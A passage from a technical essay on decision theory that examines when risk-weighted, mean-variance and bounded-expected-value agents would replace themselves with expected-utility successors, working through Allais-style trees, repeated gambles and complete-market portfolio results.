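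*Minimizing Spectral Risk Measures Applied to Markov Decision Processes* (2020) uses the same approach for an agent that wants to keep its total cost down over many steps and gives extra weight to the worst cases. This is pessimistic weighting with linear utility. The inner problem is to minimise the expected value of a convex function of the cost, and the outer problem is to choose that function. The paper proves that a best policy and a best function exist. The outer problem is much harder because it ranges over infinitely many functions, but it can be approximated using a finite set of parameters, with an error that can be bounded in advance.

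For a pessimist, then, an EU successor may have a practical advantage over a resolute copy that must compare whole plans to find the best one. The agent could still use this search to find the plan and then build a resolute copy to carry it out. But the search still requires knowing the decision tree in advance.

### An optimist may want to gamble only some of the time

If r is concave, the inequality in step 1 reverses and the proof fails. An example shows that its conclusion can fail too. Suppose r(p) = √p and the agent chooses between utility 1 for sure and a 50% chance of utility 1.5, with utility 0 otherwise.

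Taking the sure outcome scores 1. Gambling scores √0.5 × 1.5 = 1.061. Now suppose that the agent plans to gamble with probability g. It then has a chance g/2 of the best outcome and a chance 1 − g/2 of getting at least the middle one, so

V = √(1 − g/2) + 0.5 × √(g/2)

V is highest when g = 0.4, where it equals √0.8 + 0.5 × √0.2 ≈ 1.118, so the agent does best if it gambles 40% of the time. That gives it a 20% chance of the best outcome, which it weights at √0.2, or about 0.45. A bigger chance would add less to the second term of V than it would take from the first.

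At this lottery, the slope of r is 0.559 at 0.8 and 1.118 at 0.2. The local utility function therefore assigns 0.559 to the middle outcome and 0.559 + 1.118 × 0.5 = 1.118 to the best one, exactly twice as much. A successor with this function is indifferent between a 50% chance of the best outcome and the middle outcome for sure, so it has no reason to gamble 40% of the time rather than always or never.

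No other utility function does better. If the best outcome is worth more than twice as much as the middle one, the successor always gambles and scores 1.061. If it is worth less than twice as much, the successor never gambles and scores 1. The best EU successor with a definite preference scores 0.057 less than the resolute copy, which draws a random number, gambles if the number falls in the lowest 40%, and abides by the result.

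The unchanged agent also scores 1.061. If it draws the number itself and the result is to take the sure outcome, it then compares 1 for the sure outcome with 1.061 for the gamble, and gambles anyway. If it could draw again as often as it liked, and each time expected to abide by the next result, it would never choose, because a fresh draw scores 1.118, which beats both gambling outright and taking the sure outcome, whatever the last number was. With a single draw, this agent gains nothing by becoming an EU maximiser and 0.057 by becoming resolute.

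The agent could give its successor the indifferent utility function and a separate rule of breaking ties by gambling 40% of the time. This would work only because of the rule, since the utility function would permit any proportion of gambling. The arrangement is also fragile, because adding a penny to the prize for gambling would make the successor always gamble.

The problem can arise even if the agent does not want randomness for its own sake. Suppose that before choosing, the agent sees a ball that is equally likely to be any of five colours, and the colour does not affect the prizes. The best plan is to gamble after two of the colours and take the sure outcome after the other three. A successor that cares only about the prizes has no reason to treat the colours differently, although one whose utility function covered whole histories might.

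### When a concave weighting does no harm

An optimist doesn't always need to mix. With r(p) = √p and the original utilities of 0, 1 and 2, its best plan in the pooled problem is to gamble in both trees, which scores 1.054. The local utility function at that plan gives $5M about 3.3 times the utility of $1M, and an EU successor with that function strictly prefers to gamble in both trees.

Chew, Epstein and Zilcha (1986), in *A Correspondence Theorem Between Expected Utility and Smooth Utility*, give a general condition that covers this case. Suppose an EU maximiser uses the local utility function at the available lottery that maximises V. If it has exactly one favourite among the available lotteries, that favourite is the lottery that maximises V. If the favourite were a different lottery, moving a little way towards it from V's maximum would raise expected local utility, and therefore V,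 which is impossible.

The theorem holds even if r isn't convex, but only if the agent can move gradually from one lottery to another, for instance by randomising between plans. It was meant to extend results from expected utility theory to other agents. For example, the best insurance contract for a risk-averse EU maximiser pays for all damage above a deductible, and the theorem extends this result to many agents that violate independence.

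The square-root example satisfies every condition except uniqueness. The EU maximiser with the local utility function has infinitely many best plans, because all the mixtures tie. Such a tie occurs whenever the agent's best plan mixes two options that lead to different lotteries and scores higher than either of them. An EU maximiser values a mixture at the average of its parts, so it can rank the mixture top only if it ranks both parts top.

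How often this matters depends partly on the shape of people's weighting functions, and convex is only one of the shapes that researchers use to describe them. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) lists concave, convex and inverse-S functions as the empirically relevant ones. An inverse-S function exaggerates small chances of both very good and very bad results. In terms of r, it is concave at low probabilities and convex at high ones.

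The proof still works in some trees for an agent with an inverse-S function, since step 1 only has to hold for the probabilities its plans could produce. If all its plans make the best outcome very likely and differ only in a small risk of disaster, those probabilities fall in the convex part of the function. If the plans differ in their small chances of a jackpot, the probabilities fall in the concave part, and the agent may want to mix plans.

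The best evidence that randomising can bring a substantial gain comes from a model of gambling. *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!* (2021) computes the best stopping plan for someone who weights probabilities in this way and also treats gains and losses differently, as in cumulative prospect theory. In one two-period case, the best plan scores 0.0581 without randomising and 0.0657 with it, which is 13% more. In a longer case, randomising raises the score only from 0.33694 to 0.33696.

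These results come from a model, and the size of the gain depends heavily on its parameters. But they do mean that the effect in the square-root example isn't specific to that function. I'd guess that most agents with inverse-S weighting would want to mix in some choices.

### Agents that want expected utility kept within a range

Armstrong's agents, which maximise some function f of the expected value of U, cause a more serious problem. They are designed this way because a maximiser of expected U might choose an extreme policy with dangerous side effects, whereas an agent that wants the expected value of U to be neither too low nor too high has no need to. Armstrong admits that the design still permits a mixture of an extreme policy and a deliberately inefficient one. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes later work on a similar design, an AI system that tries to make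 the expected value of some variable equal to a given target.

In *Agents that don't become maximisers*, the agent has three actions, which set U to 0, 5 and 10. It is satisfied if the expected value of U is between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the remaining two. A policy specifies a choice from each of the three possible pairs, so there are eight deterministic policies.

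Two of the eight policies are cyclic. One takes 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0, and the other makes the opposite choice each time. Both give an expected value of (0 + 5 + 10)/3 = 5, which is what the agent wants. The other six are the only ones an EU maximiser with definite preferences could follow, and they give about 1.7, 3.3, 6.7 or 8.3, all outside the range.

Choosing at random from every pair also gives 5. An EU maximiser will do that only if it is indifferent between all three actions, and then it would be just as willing to follow any other policy. The square-root example has the same difficulty. The local utility function doesn't help either, because f is flat inside the range. A small change in any probability therefore makes no difference to the agent, and the local utility function gives every outcome the same value.

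So no EU successor with definite preferences can carry out the plan. But this agent does not need a successor, since it can wait to see which action disappears. If 5 is still available, it takes 5. If only 0 and 10 are left, it tosses a coin between them. Its expected value is 5 in each case, and so 5 overall. Its later choices do not conflict with its plan.

Armstrong notes that this stability depends on the numbers. If the actions give 0, 4 and 11, the two circular policies still give 5, and the other six still fall outside the range. But if the 11 disappears, no mixture of the remaining actions gets above 4. The agent then can't be satisfied, so it has no reason to prefer the 4 to the 0. Beforehand it did have a reason, because if it aims for 5 in the other two cases, taking the 4 makes the overall expected value about 4.7, which is in the range, and taking the 0 makes it about 3.3, which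 is not. It would therefore want to alter itself before the removal, and a successor that chose at random from every pair would be good enough.

Satisficers, by contrast, can become EU maximisers without losing anything, although they don't have to. They want the expected value of U to be at least some minimum, and their f never falls as the expected value rises, so if any plan satisfies them, a U-maximiser's plan does too.

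A companion post, *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers*, is less convincing as a counterexample. Its agent, a "doubly bounded satisficer", will see two numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and receive whichever it picks. Its policy is to pick the higher number if both are above ½, and otherwise to pick at random. The post says that this policy has an expected value of 19/48 and matches no natural utility function. The correct expected value is 25/48, or about 0.521, because the higher of two numbers that are both above ½ averages 5/6, not 1/3.

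More importantly, the agent cares only about the expected value, not the policy. An EU maximiser whose ideal number was about 0.52, and which always picked the nearer of the two numbers, would have almost exactly the same expected value. By moving that ideal number between 0 and 1, the agent can get any expected value from 1/3 to 2/3, the full range that any policy could achieve. This reply doesn't apply to the three-action example, whose options are too few and too far apart for such an adjustment.

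## How the choices it expects fix the utility function

A pessimist can always build an expected-utility successor that carries out its best advance plan, by giving the successor the local utility function at that plan. But the best plan depends on which choices the agent expects to face, so the successor's utility function depends on those expectations as well as on the agent's preferences. That function is usually not the agent's own u, as the Allais trees show.

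### The switch between the two trees

Let k be the successor's utility for $5M on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $1M has utility 1. As we saw, the successor will follow the best plan in the $1M tree only if k is below 1.1, and the best plan in the $0 tree only if k is above 1.1. The agent's own utility function, u, gives $5M a utility of 2 on this scale.

Now suppose the agent will face the $1M tree with probability q and the $0 tree otherwise. A pessimist gains nothing by acting differently in the two trees, so it has only two plans to compare. If it always takes the money, its chance of getting $1M is 0.89q from an orange ball and 0.11 from a white one. If it always gambles, it has a 0.10 chance of $5M and loses 0.01 from its chance of getting at least $1M. With r(p) = p², the scores are

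V(take) = (0.11 + 0.89q)²

V(gamble) = (0.10 + 0.89q)² + 0.10²

The first minus the second is 0.01 × (0.21 + 1.78q) − 0.01, or 0.0178q − 0.0079. This is zero when q = 0.0079/0.0178, which is about 0.444. The successor should gamble if q is below that value and take the money if q is above it.

| q | V(take) | V(gamble) | k from the local utility function at the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0121 | 0.0200 | 2 |
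| 0.25 | 0.1106 | 0.1140 | 1.31 |
| 0.75 | 0.6045 | 0.5991 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9901 | 1 |

As q rises towards 0.444, the k in the last column falls gradually to about 1.20, and then it drops straight to 1. To find the right k, the agent has to compare the two plans' scores on V. Checking that a utility function and a plan fit each other isn't enough, because at every q a successor with the local utility function for always gambling will gamble, and one with the local utility function for always taking the money will take it.

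An agent that misjudges q loses little. The two plans score almost the same near the switch, and the largest possible loss is 0.0099, which occurs when the agent keeps its own u and then faces the $1M tree for certain.

How cautious the successor is depends on how likely the agent is to end up with exactly $1M, so q is only partly a measure of how secure the agent is. If the orange ball pays $5M, the agent is better off still, but taking the money after a white ball scores 1.7921 and gambling scores 1.9602, so it should gamble. With this r, k is 1 plus the ratio of the chance of $5M to the chance of at least $1M. A large chance of exactly $1M therefore brings k closer to 1. When the agent never ends up with exactly $1M, the two chances are equal and k is 2, which is the agent's own value, so the successor inherits u when the agent's prospects are all or nothing.

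### An investor with a target

A mean-variance investor shows the same dependence in a problem where the answer is a formula. This investor wants its final wealth W to have a high average and a low variance, and it maximises

J = E[W] − (g/2) × Var[W]

where E means the average and g says how much it dislikes variance. The approach goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz in 1952. The investor isn't an EU maximiser, because variance depends on the square of the average, so J is not linear in the probabilities. It can even turn down a free gift. With g = 0.1 per dollar, a 1% chance of $100 has an average of $1 and a variance of 99, so it scores 1 − 4.95 = −3.95, and the investor would rather have nothing.

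The proof that a pessimist can use an EU successor works here too.

1. Var[W] is E[W²] − (E[W])², so J = E[W] − (g/2)E[W²] + (g/2)(E[W])². Only the last term is not an ordinary expectation.
2. Let m be the average wealth under the best plan. A square lies on or above its tangent lines, so (E[W])² is at least 2m × E[W] − m², with equality at the best plan.
3. Replace the last term by this smaller amount. The result is the expectation of W − (g/2)W² + gmW, less a constant. It equals J at the best plan and is no greater than J anywhere else. The plan that maximises J therefore maximises this expectation as well.
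4. Completing the square turns the function into −(g/2)(W − c)² plus a constant, where c = m + 1/g.

So the investor's best plan is also that of an EU maximiser with a quadratic utility function, who wants final wealth as close as possible to a target c. Zhou and Li (2000), in *Continuous-Time Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, solved the problem this way for an investor who can trade at any moment, and Li and Ng (2000) did the same for one who trades at fixed intervals. They needed to because backward induction works on the quadratic problem but not on the original one.

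The target contains m, which the investor doesn't know until it has solved the problem. In the standard complete market, there is a simple answer. The investor can trade a stock continuously, borrow as much as it likes, and arrange any final payoff that depends on the stock's path, provided it can pay for it. We assume the interest rate is zero. The market's reward for risk, θ, is the stock's expected return divided by its volatility, and T is the number of years left. For each possible future, let ξ be today's price of a dollar delivered in that future, divided by that future's probability. ξ is low in futures where the stock does well. The average of ξ is 1, and the average of ξ² is exp(θ²T).

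To get close to c for a given budget, the investor should fall short of it by more where dollars are more expensive, in proportion to the price, so W = c − λξ for some number λ. Taking averages gives m = c − λ, and since c = m + 1/g, λ must be 1/g. The payoff has to cost what the investor has now, x₀. Its cost is the average of ξW, which is c − exp(θ²T)/g. Therefore

c = x₀ + exp(θ²T)/g

Meng (2018), in *Dynamic Mean-Variance Portfolio Optimisation*, gets the same final wealth by a similar calculation. With x₀ = $100, g = 0.1, θ = 0.4 and ten years left, exp(1.6) is 4.953 and the target is about $149.5. Since ξ is always positive, wealth always ends up below the target, so the successor never reaches the part of its utility function where more money is worse.

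The utility function the investor adopts depends on its present wealth, the time left and the state of the market, none of which is a preference. It also depends on how often the investor can trade. *Time Consistent Behavioral Portfolio Policy for Dynamic Mean-Variance Formulation* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2014) restates Li and Ng's formula for fixed trading dates. With one stock, one trade a year and a mean yearly return of 0.4 standard deviations, exp(1.6) becomes 1.16^10, and the target falls to about $144.1.

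The target is also sensitive to errors about the future. If θ were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the target would be about $124.6. Li, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *The mean-variance portfolio selection based on the average and current profitability*, warn that a committed investor's choices depend on returns over the whole period, which are hard to estimate, and that small errors can grow large.

### The date of the rewrite

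Suppose the investor does nothing for five years and still has $100. If it rewrites itself then, its target is about $122.3, using exp(0.8) = 2.226. If it had rewritten itself at the start, it would now have $100 and a target of $149.5.

Each successor's best plan is to hold stock in proportion to the gap between its present wealth and its target. If the stock's volatility is 20% a year, θ = 0.4 means an expected return of 8%, and the holding is twice the gap. With $100 and five years left, the early successor holds about $99 of stock and the late one about $45.

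The two dates give the same target only if the investor has about $127.3 when five years remain, which is its average wealth at that point under the original plan. With more than that, it would set a higher target than it did at the start, and with less, a lower one. This is the mean-variance investor's version of the conflict at 9.05. The early successor takes more risk after losses because it is further from its target. An investor that recalculates takes the same risk whatever it has won or lost, since its target moves with its wealth.

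Rewriting is worth much more with ten years left than with five. If the investor stays as it is and correctly predicts its later choices, it holds a constant $20 of stock and scores 108.0 with ten years left. The successor with a target scores 119.8, so the investor would give up nearly $12 of its $100 for the rewrite. With five years left and $100, the gain is about $2.

Under the formulas, with these numbers, the committed investor ends up richer than the one that can't commit about 97.5% of the time. Meng says this always happens, but the committed investor can lose badly because it buys more stock as it falls behind. If the market does 2.5 standard deviations worse than average over the ten years, the committed investor ends up with about $40 and the uncommitted one with about $84. The early successor accepts this risk because J, judged from the start, gives such a small chance little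 weight.

The rank-dependent agent has the same problem. In the earlier example, a coin flip at 8.00 leads either to $5M or to the $1M tree. The local utility function at the best plan gives a k of about 1.55 if the agent rewrites itself before the coin lands, and a k of 1 if it waits until the coin has landed tails.

An agent that foresees this should rewrite itself as soon as it can, because if it waits, a later self with a different idea of the best plan will choose the utility function. Rewriting early doesn't require giving up any information, since an EU successor still learns from what happens and adjusts its choices while only its utility function stays fixed. The argument for waiting is that the agent may not yet know what kinds of choice it will face. This matters more for the target, which can be far off if the estimate of θ is wrong, than for the Allais trees, where the loss is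 small.

### Many independent gambles

So far the agent has faced one tree or one long investment. When it instead faces many small, mostly unrelated risks, as in much of life, the successor's utility function comes close to u.

Paul Samuelson once offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an EU maximiser with a utility function over wealth can't accept the hundred bets if it would refuse a single one at every level of wealth it might reach along the way. Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, points out that a rank-dependent agent can make both choices. With r(p) = p² and utility linear in money, one bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 300 = −25 dollars, but three or more together have positive value. A hundred are worth about $4,155 (Thoma gives $4,004.56, which is a little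 low).

For this r there is a simple rule when the lottery is normal, meaning that its outcomes follow a bell curve. V is the average of the worse of two independent draws. Two draws from a bell curve differ on average by 2/√π, or 1.128, standard deviations, and the worse one lies half of that below the mean. So

V = mean − 0.564 × standard deviation

The sum of n normal gambles, each with mean 1 and standard deviation 10, has mean n. If the gambles are independent, the sum's standard deviation is only 10√n.

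| Number of gambles | Mean | Standard deviation | V | V per gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | −4.64 | −4.64 |
| 10 | 10 | 31.6 | −7.84 | −0.78 |
| 32 | 32 | 56.6 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 43.6 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,436 | 0.94 |

The agent refuses a single gamble, and any bundle smaller than 32, but accepts larger ones.

If the gambles come one at a time and the agent learns each result before the next offer, the unchanged agent does badly. It would refuse the last gamble because no others would be left to combine it with. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so it also refuses the one before, and so on back to the first. It scores 0, whereas a plan to accept all hundred scores 43.6. A naive agent accepts at first, then stops when roughly thirty remain.

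This quantifies the remark in Armstrong's *Closest stable alternative preferences* that an agent making trillions of related decisions is under a lot of pressure to become an expected-utility maximiser. The loss from staying unchanged grows almost in proportion to the number of gambles. However, the pressure is greatest when the decisions are unrelated except that the same agent makes them all.

Here the agent does very well by becoming an EU maximiser with its existing u. Such a successor accepts every gamble with a positive mean. But this is a good idea only if enough gambles are coming. With 20, the same successor would accept them all and score −5.2, and the agent would have done better not to rewrite itself.

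### Armstrong's result

The same thing happens to a much wider class of agents. Armstrong (2009), in *Expected utility without the independence axiom*, replaces independence with two weaker conditions. He first fixes a utility function and uses it to measure the mean and standard deviation of every lottery.

- The standard deviation bound: if a lottery's standard deviation is a small enough fraction of its mean, the agent values it at almost its mean.
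- The agent is not risk loving, so it never prefers a lottery with a positive mean to getting that mean for certain.

The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² meets both conditions on the scale of u. Two independent draws from any lottery differ by at most √2 standard deviations on average, so V is at most about 0.71 standard deviations below the mean.

Suppose the agent will have to accept or refuse n independent lotteries, all with the same positive mean β and with standard deviations below some fixed limit K. If it accepts them all, the total has mean nβ and a standard deviation below K√n. The ratio of standard deviation to mean is then below K/(β√n), which approaches zero as n grows. By the first condition, for any small fraction ε and a large enough n, the agent values the total at more than (1 − ε)nβ. If it refuses more than a fraction ε of the lotteries, the mean is at most (1 − ε)nβ,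 and by the second condition the agent values the result at no more than that. So it must accept nearly all of them. Armstrong extends the proof to lotteries whose means differ but all exceed some fixed positive amount. The agent must then accept lotteries that make up nearly all of the total mean.

He concludes that expected utility "sneaks in via aggregation". The proof supports this for an agent that judges its choices as a whole, as an agent does when it scores a successor. It doesn't show that an unchanged agent deciding one gamble at a time would behave like an expected utility maximiser. The proof also allows the agent to refuse a small proportion of the gambles, without restricting which ones.

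The utility function has to be in place beforehand, as Armstrong added after readers pointed it out. For the rank-dependent agent, the natural choice is the u in its formula, which need not be money. Suppose u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), which gives the same aversion to risk at every level of wealth. An EU maximiser with this u values each normally distributed gamble at its mean minus α/2 times its variance, however many it takes. With α = 0.03, the gamble above is worth −0.5 to it, and a thousand of them are worth −500. With r(p) = p², the rank-dependent agent with the same u values any set of gambles at most 0.69/α below the EU maximiser's value. (The worse of two draws can at most double the average of e^(−αx), and doubling it lowers the value by ln 2/α.) So if α is 0.03, it also refuses the gambles, however many it is offered. As the gambles accumulate, it comes close to judging them by the expected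 value of its own u, not by the expected amount of money.

### How close to u, and for which choices

The local utility function shows why this happens. The slope of the successor's utility function at a total of x is 2 × P(total is at least x) × the slope of u. If the agent accepts 10,000 of the gambles, its total has a standard deviation of 1,000, so that probability hardly changes across the range of a single gamble, about 10 either way. The slope differs by less than 1% over a step of 10, so for a gamble of this size the successor is almost exactly a u-maximiser.

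Over the whole range of possible totals, the slope of the new utility function falls from twice that of u to almost nothing, so the agent can choose differently from a u-maximiser when the stakes are as large as everything else put together. Suppose the agent is offered one more independent gamble, with mean 100 and standard deviation 1,000. The total standard deviation would rise from 1,000 to 1,414, which would lower the agent's valuation by 234. That outweighs the gain of 100, so the agent should refuse, while a u-maximiser would accept. If the extra gamble had a standard deviation of only 10, its risk would lower the valuation by just 0.03. Taken on its own, that smaller gamble would need a mean of 5.64 to be worth accepting. Unresolved risk elsewhere makes a pessimist less cautious about small gambles, much as Thoma and Weisberg found when they gave each Allais prize a spread of possible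 lives.

Thoma argues from results like these that Buchak's theory is no real alternative to expected utility theory. A resolute agent that considers all the risky choices in its life will treat small gambles almost as an EU maximiser does, so the theory can't justify the everyday caution that motivated it. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, replies that the exceptions matter. The agreement fails when options have equal means. A coin flip between 2 and 0 always scores lower than a sure 1, however often the choice is repeated, though over 10,000 repetitions the coin flips score only 56 less than the sure option's 10,000. The agreement also fails when the stakes are high, as they are for a political leader deciding whether to start a war, and those decisions are the most important to get right.

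For an agent building a successor, the two accounts describe the same utility function at different scales, and Wilkinson's point about high stakes matters more. An agent that adopted u itself because most of its choices were low-stakes could lose heavily on a single high-stakes one.

The number of gambles needed can also be far larger than in the example of 32. Wilkinson compares a sure 1 with a 1% chance of 101, and mistakenly says that with r(p) = p² and utility linear in value, the agent prefers the gamble after 11 repetitions. Eleven repetitions of the gamble score only about 1.1, while eleven sure 1s score 11. The gamble's mean is only 0.01 higher than the sure thing and its standard deviation is about 10, so the agent needs more than 320,000 repetitions to prefer it. At the same standard deviation, an advantage a hundred times smaller takes ten thousand times as many gambles.

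### Gambles that move together

Armstrong's proof depends on the gambles being independent. If every pair has a positive correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total no longer shrinks towards zero relative to the mean. In the example, V per gamble approaches 1 − 5.64√ρ as the number of gambles grows, which is negative if ρ is above about 0.031.

A very small correlation is therefore enough to break the result. With a correlation of 2%, the agent needs 86 gambles instead of 32. At 3% it needs 686, and at 4% no number is enough. The agent's best plan at 4% is to refuse them all, but a successor with the agent's u would accept them all.

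Correlations of a few percent are common. Investments rise and fall with the same economy, and an agent that judges every gamble with one model of the world will be wrong about many of them at once. An agent that expected independent gambles but faced slightly correlated ones would have chosen the wrong utility function, and every further gamble would add to the damage.

### Gambles that compound

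The other assumption is that gains and losses add up, but investments often multiply wealth instead. In the earlier coin toss from ergodicity economics, each toss raises your stake by 50% or cuts it by 40%. Collins explains in *Risk and loss aversion in ergodicity economics* that someone who keeps staking everything loses about 5% of their wealth per toss over time.

An EU maximiser whose u is linear in wealth stakes everything on every toss, because this raises average wealth by 5% each time. The rank-dependent agent with r(p) = p² values that plan below keeping the money, however many tosses there are. Its V is the average of the worse of two independent draws of final wealth W. The worse of two amounts is never more than the square root of their product, so V is never more than the square of the average of √W. Staking everything multiplies this upper bound by (√1.5 + √0.6)²/4 ≈ 0.9993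 on every toss, so V is always less than the starting wealth.

The limit also shows roughly which utility function the successor should have, because it equals what a lottery is worth to an EU maximiser with utility √W. Over a long run, V for a fixed betting fraction grows at the same rate as this limit. So if the agent must stake the same fraction of its wealth each time, the best fraction is close to the one that maximises the average of √W, which is 50%. At that fraction, V eventually grows by about 1.25% per toss. The u-maximiser stakes 100%, and an agent with logarithmic utility stakes 25%.

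The same V therefore leads to a linear utility function when the payoffs of many independent gambles add, and to one close to a square root when they multiply. No single function gives the rank-dependent agent the right successor in both cases, although commenters on *On The Independence Axiom* argued that an EU maximiser with one fixed function could handle both.

When gambles add up, nearly all of a plan's value comes from ordinary results close to the mean, so r hardly affects how plans compare. When gambles multiply, most of the average comes from a few extremely lucky runs of tosses. A pessimist squares the probability of those runs, so they add almost nothing to the plan's value.

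## How far the utility function is left undetermined

As we saw, an EU successor carries out the best plan in the $1M tree whenever k, its utility for $5M, is below 1.1, on a scale where $0 has utility 0 and $1M has utility 1. Even a successor with k = 0.3, which prefers $1M to $5M, would carry it out. If we rule out successors that prefer less money, k can be anything from 1 up to 1.1. All of these successors score 1, so V gives the agent no reason to pick one over another. The local utility function gives k = 1, the bottom of the range.

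The $0 tree restricts the utility function even less, since any k above 1.1 works. Neither tree restricts the utility of amounts it never pays, such as $2M.

An agent that expects to face many different choices has less freedom in which utility function it adopts. The clearest results come from finance, where an investor can choose among a vast number of portfolios.

### Portfolios that also maximise an expected utility

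*Rationalizing Investors Choice* (Bernard, Chen and Vanduffel, 2018) studies investors who care only about the probability distribution of their final wealth and never prefer less wealth to more. Together, these conditions are equivalent to respecting first-order dominance, which means that if one portfolio has at least as high a chance as another of exceeding any given level of wealth, the investor does not rank it lower. Rank-dependent agents qualify, whether pessimists or optimists. The paper proves that the best portfolio for any such investor is also best for an expected-utility investor with some concave utility function.

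For simplicity, suppose there are finitely many equally likely states of the world. Let ξᵢ be today's price of a dollar delivered in state i, divided by that state's probability, and let xᵢ be the wealth that the best portfolio pays in state i.

1. If the investor held more wealth in an expensive state than in a cheap one, it could swap the two amounts. The distribution of its wealth would stay the same, the portfolio would cost less, and it could spend the saving. So the best portfolio pays more where dollars are cheaper.
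2. Take any concave function U whose slope at each xᵢ is ξᵢ. Such a function exists because, by step 1, the required slopes fall as wealth rises.
3. Because U is concave, U(x) − ξᵢx is highest at x = xᵢ.
4. Average this over all the states. Portfolios that cost the same have the same average of ξᵢx, so none of them has a higher expected U than the best portfolio.

The proof uses only the slopes of U at the chosen levels of wealth. Between those levels, U can take any shape that keeps it concave, so many functions fit. One comes from Peleg and Yaari's *A Price Characterization of Efficient Random Variables* (1975), which used prices to characterise the least risky members of a set of payoffs. The slope of their function falls linearly from each chosen level to the next. The function that Bernard and colleagues propose has a constant slope between levels, which drops suddenly at each one.

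These functions can lead to different choices, even though successors with either one would buy the same portfolio. Suppose there are three states with ξ equal to 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the best portfolio pays $50, $100 and $200 in them. Someone then offers the successor an even chance of $190 or $50 in place of a sure $100. With Peleg and Yaari's function, the successor would gain 69.75 units of utility by winning and lose 62.5 by losing, so it accepts. With the other function, it would gain 45 and lose 50, so it refuses.

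### When only one function fits

The freedom disappears if ξ can take any positive value and no single value has a positive probability. The utility function is then

U(x) = ∫ F_ξ⁻¹(1 − F(y)) dy, with y running from c to x

Here F(y) is the probability that the best portfolio pays y or less, and F_ξ⁻¹(p) is the price that ξ stays below with probability p. The portfolio pays more where dollars are cheaper, so it pays more than y in the states where they are cheapest, which have total probability 1 − F(y). F_ξ⁻¹(1 − F(y)) is the highest price among those states. The slope of U at y is therefore the price of a dollar in the state where the portfolio pays exactly y. The constant c only determines where U is zero.

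Bernard and colleagues prove that only one concave utility function fits, up to changes of scale and zero point. If the portfolio's payments cover a range without gaps, every level in that range is paid in some state, so the prices determine the function's slope throughout the range.

Hu and colleagues' rank-dependent investor with exponential utility puts half as much into risky assets as an EU investor with the same α. If the market price of risk is constant, the rank-dependent investor's final wealth follows a bell curve half as wide as the EU investor's. The formula gives any investor whose final wealth follows a bell curve an exponential utility function, with an α inversely proportional to the curve's width. For the rank-dependent investor, that α is 2α, the same answer as before.

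The mean-variance investor's best payoff was W = c − ξ/g, with c now standing for its target. This pays y when ξ = g(c − y), so U has slope g(c − y) at y and equals −(g/2)(y − c)² plus a constant. This investor can turn down a free gift, which violates first-order dominance, but the formula requires only that the portfolio pay more where dollars are cheaper. This quadratic is therefore the only concave utility function that fits below the target.

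A third case, more like the $1M tree, is an investor with utility linear in money and r(p) = p^γ, where γ is greater than 1. Bernard and colleagues use He and Zhou's 2011 result that this investor's best payoff is a fixed amount B in the cheapest states and nothing in the others. The matching utility function rises in a straight line up to B and is flat above it. An EU successor with this function gains no utility from having more than B, much as a successor with k = 1 gains none from having more than $1M.

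In the $1M tree, k = 1 is only one of the values that work. The investor's function, by contrast, has to be flat above B. The market offered extra dollars in some states at prices close to zero, and the best plan didn't include them. An EU successor would buy them if its function sloped upward at all above B.

### Where the result stops

The function is unique only among concave functions. Bernard and colleagues also give an example with two states in which no concave function fits. The states have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and ξ is 0.75 in the unlikely state and 1.125 in the likely one. The investor cares only about the largest amount of wealth that it has at least a 2/3 chance of reaching. With $90 to spend, it buys $120 in the likely state and nothing in the other. For the same money, it could have had $120 in the unlikely state and $80 in the likely one, which every concave utility function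 ranks higher. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at $120 does fit, but it isn't concave. The swap in step 1 fails because exchanging payments between states that aren't equally likely changes the distribution.

The theorem covers optimists, although no EU successor could carry out the best plan of the optimist we saw earlier. That plan treated ball colours differently when the colour didn't affect the prizes. In the market, however, states differ in price, so an EU investor has a reason to put its large payoffs in the cheap ones.

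The market also has to be complete, meaning that the investor can buy any payoff it can afford. Decision trees offer only a few lotteries, so they are far from complete. Bernard and Sturm (2022), in *Cost-efficiency in Incomplete Markets*, extended the result to markets where some payoffs are unavailable, under a stronger condition they call "diversification-loving". If several portfolios have the same distribution, the investor must like any blend of them at least as much as each one alone. A rank-dependent agent with convex r and concave u satisfies this condition. An optimist may not, so the result is not guaranteed for it in an incomplete market.

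### How more choices narrow the range

A small change to the $1M tree narrows the range of k. Suppose an orange ball pays $1M or $5M with equal chances. After a white ball, the successor chooses between $1M for sure and a gamble that pays $5M or nothing, and it learns the gamble's chance of paying $5M before choosing. At the time of the rewrite, the agent knows only the possible values of this chance and that they are equally likely.

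| Possible chances of $5M | Values of k that carry out the best plan |
|---|---|
| 10/11 only | any above 1.1 |
| 5%, 15%, and so on up to 95% | 1.33 to 1.54 |
| 0.5%, 1.5%, and so on up to 99.5% | 1.46 to 1.48 |
| anything from 0 to 100% | 1.478 |

In the second row, the best plan is to refuse a 65% chance and accept a 75% chance, so k must lie between 1/0.75 and 1/0.65. Each further possibility near the point where the plan switches narrows this range.

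*Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2019) proves a much more general result about an experimenter who learns a person's preferences by offering pairs of options. Suppose the experimenter considers only expected-utility preferences, excluding total indifference. As the pairs cover the possible lotteries more and more densely, all the preferences that fit the person's choices converge on a single one. The pairs need only cover a small region of lotteries, provided it has as many dimensions as the full set, because an expected-utility maximiser's choices there determine its choices everywhere else.

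The experimenter has to consider only a suitable class of preferences. Total indifference is consistent with any choices, so if the class is too broad, some preferences that fit every answer may still drift towards indifference as the answers accumulate. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) describes the same problem for utility functions, where a series of functions can fit more and more choices and still converge on the wrong function. For a broad family of models with payoffs in money, assuming that more money is better prevents this. The same assumption set the lower limit of k at 1 in the $1M tree.

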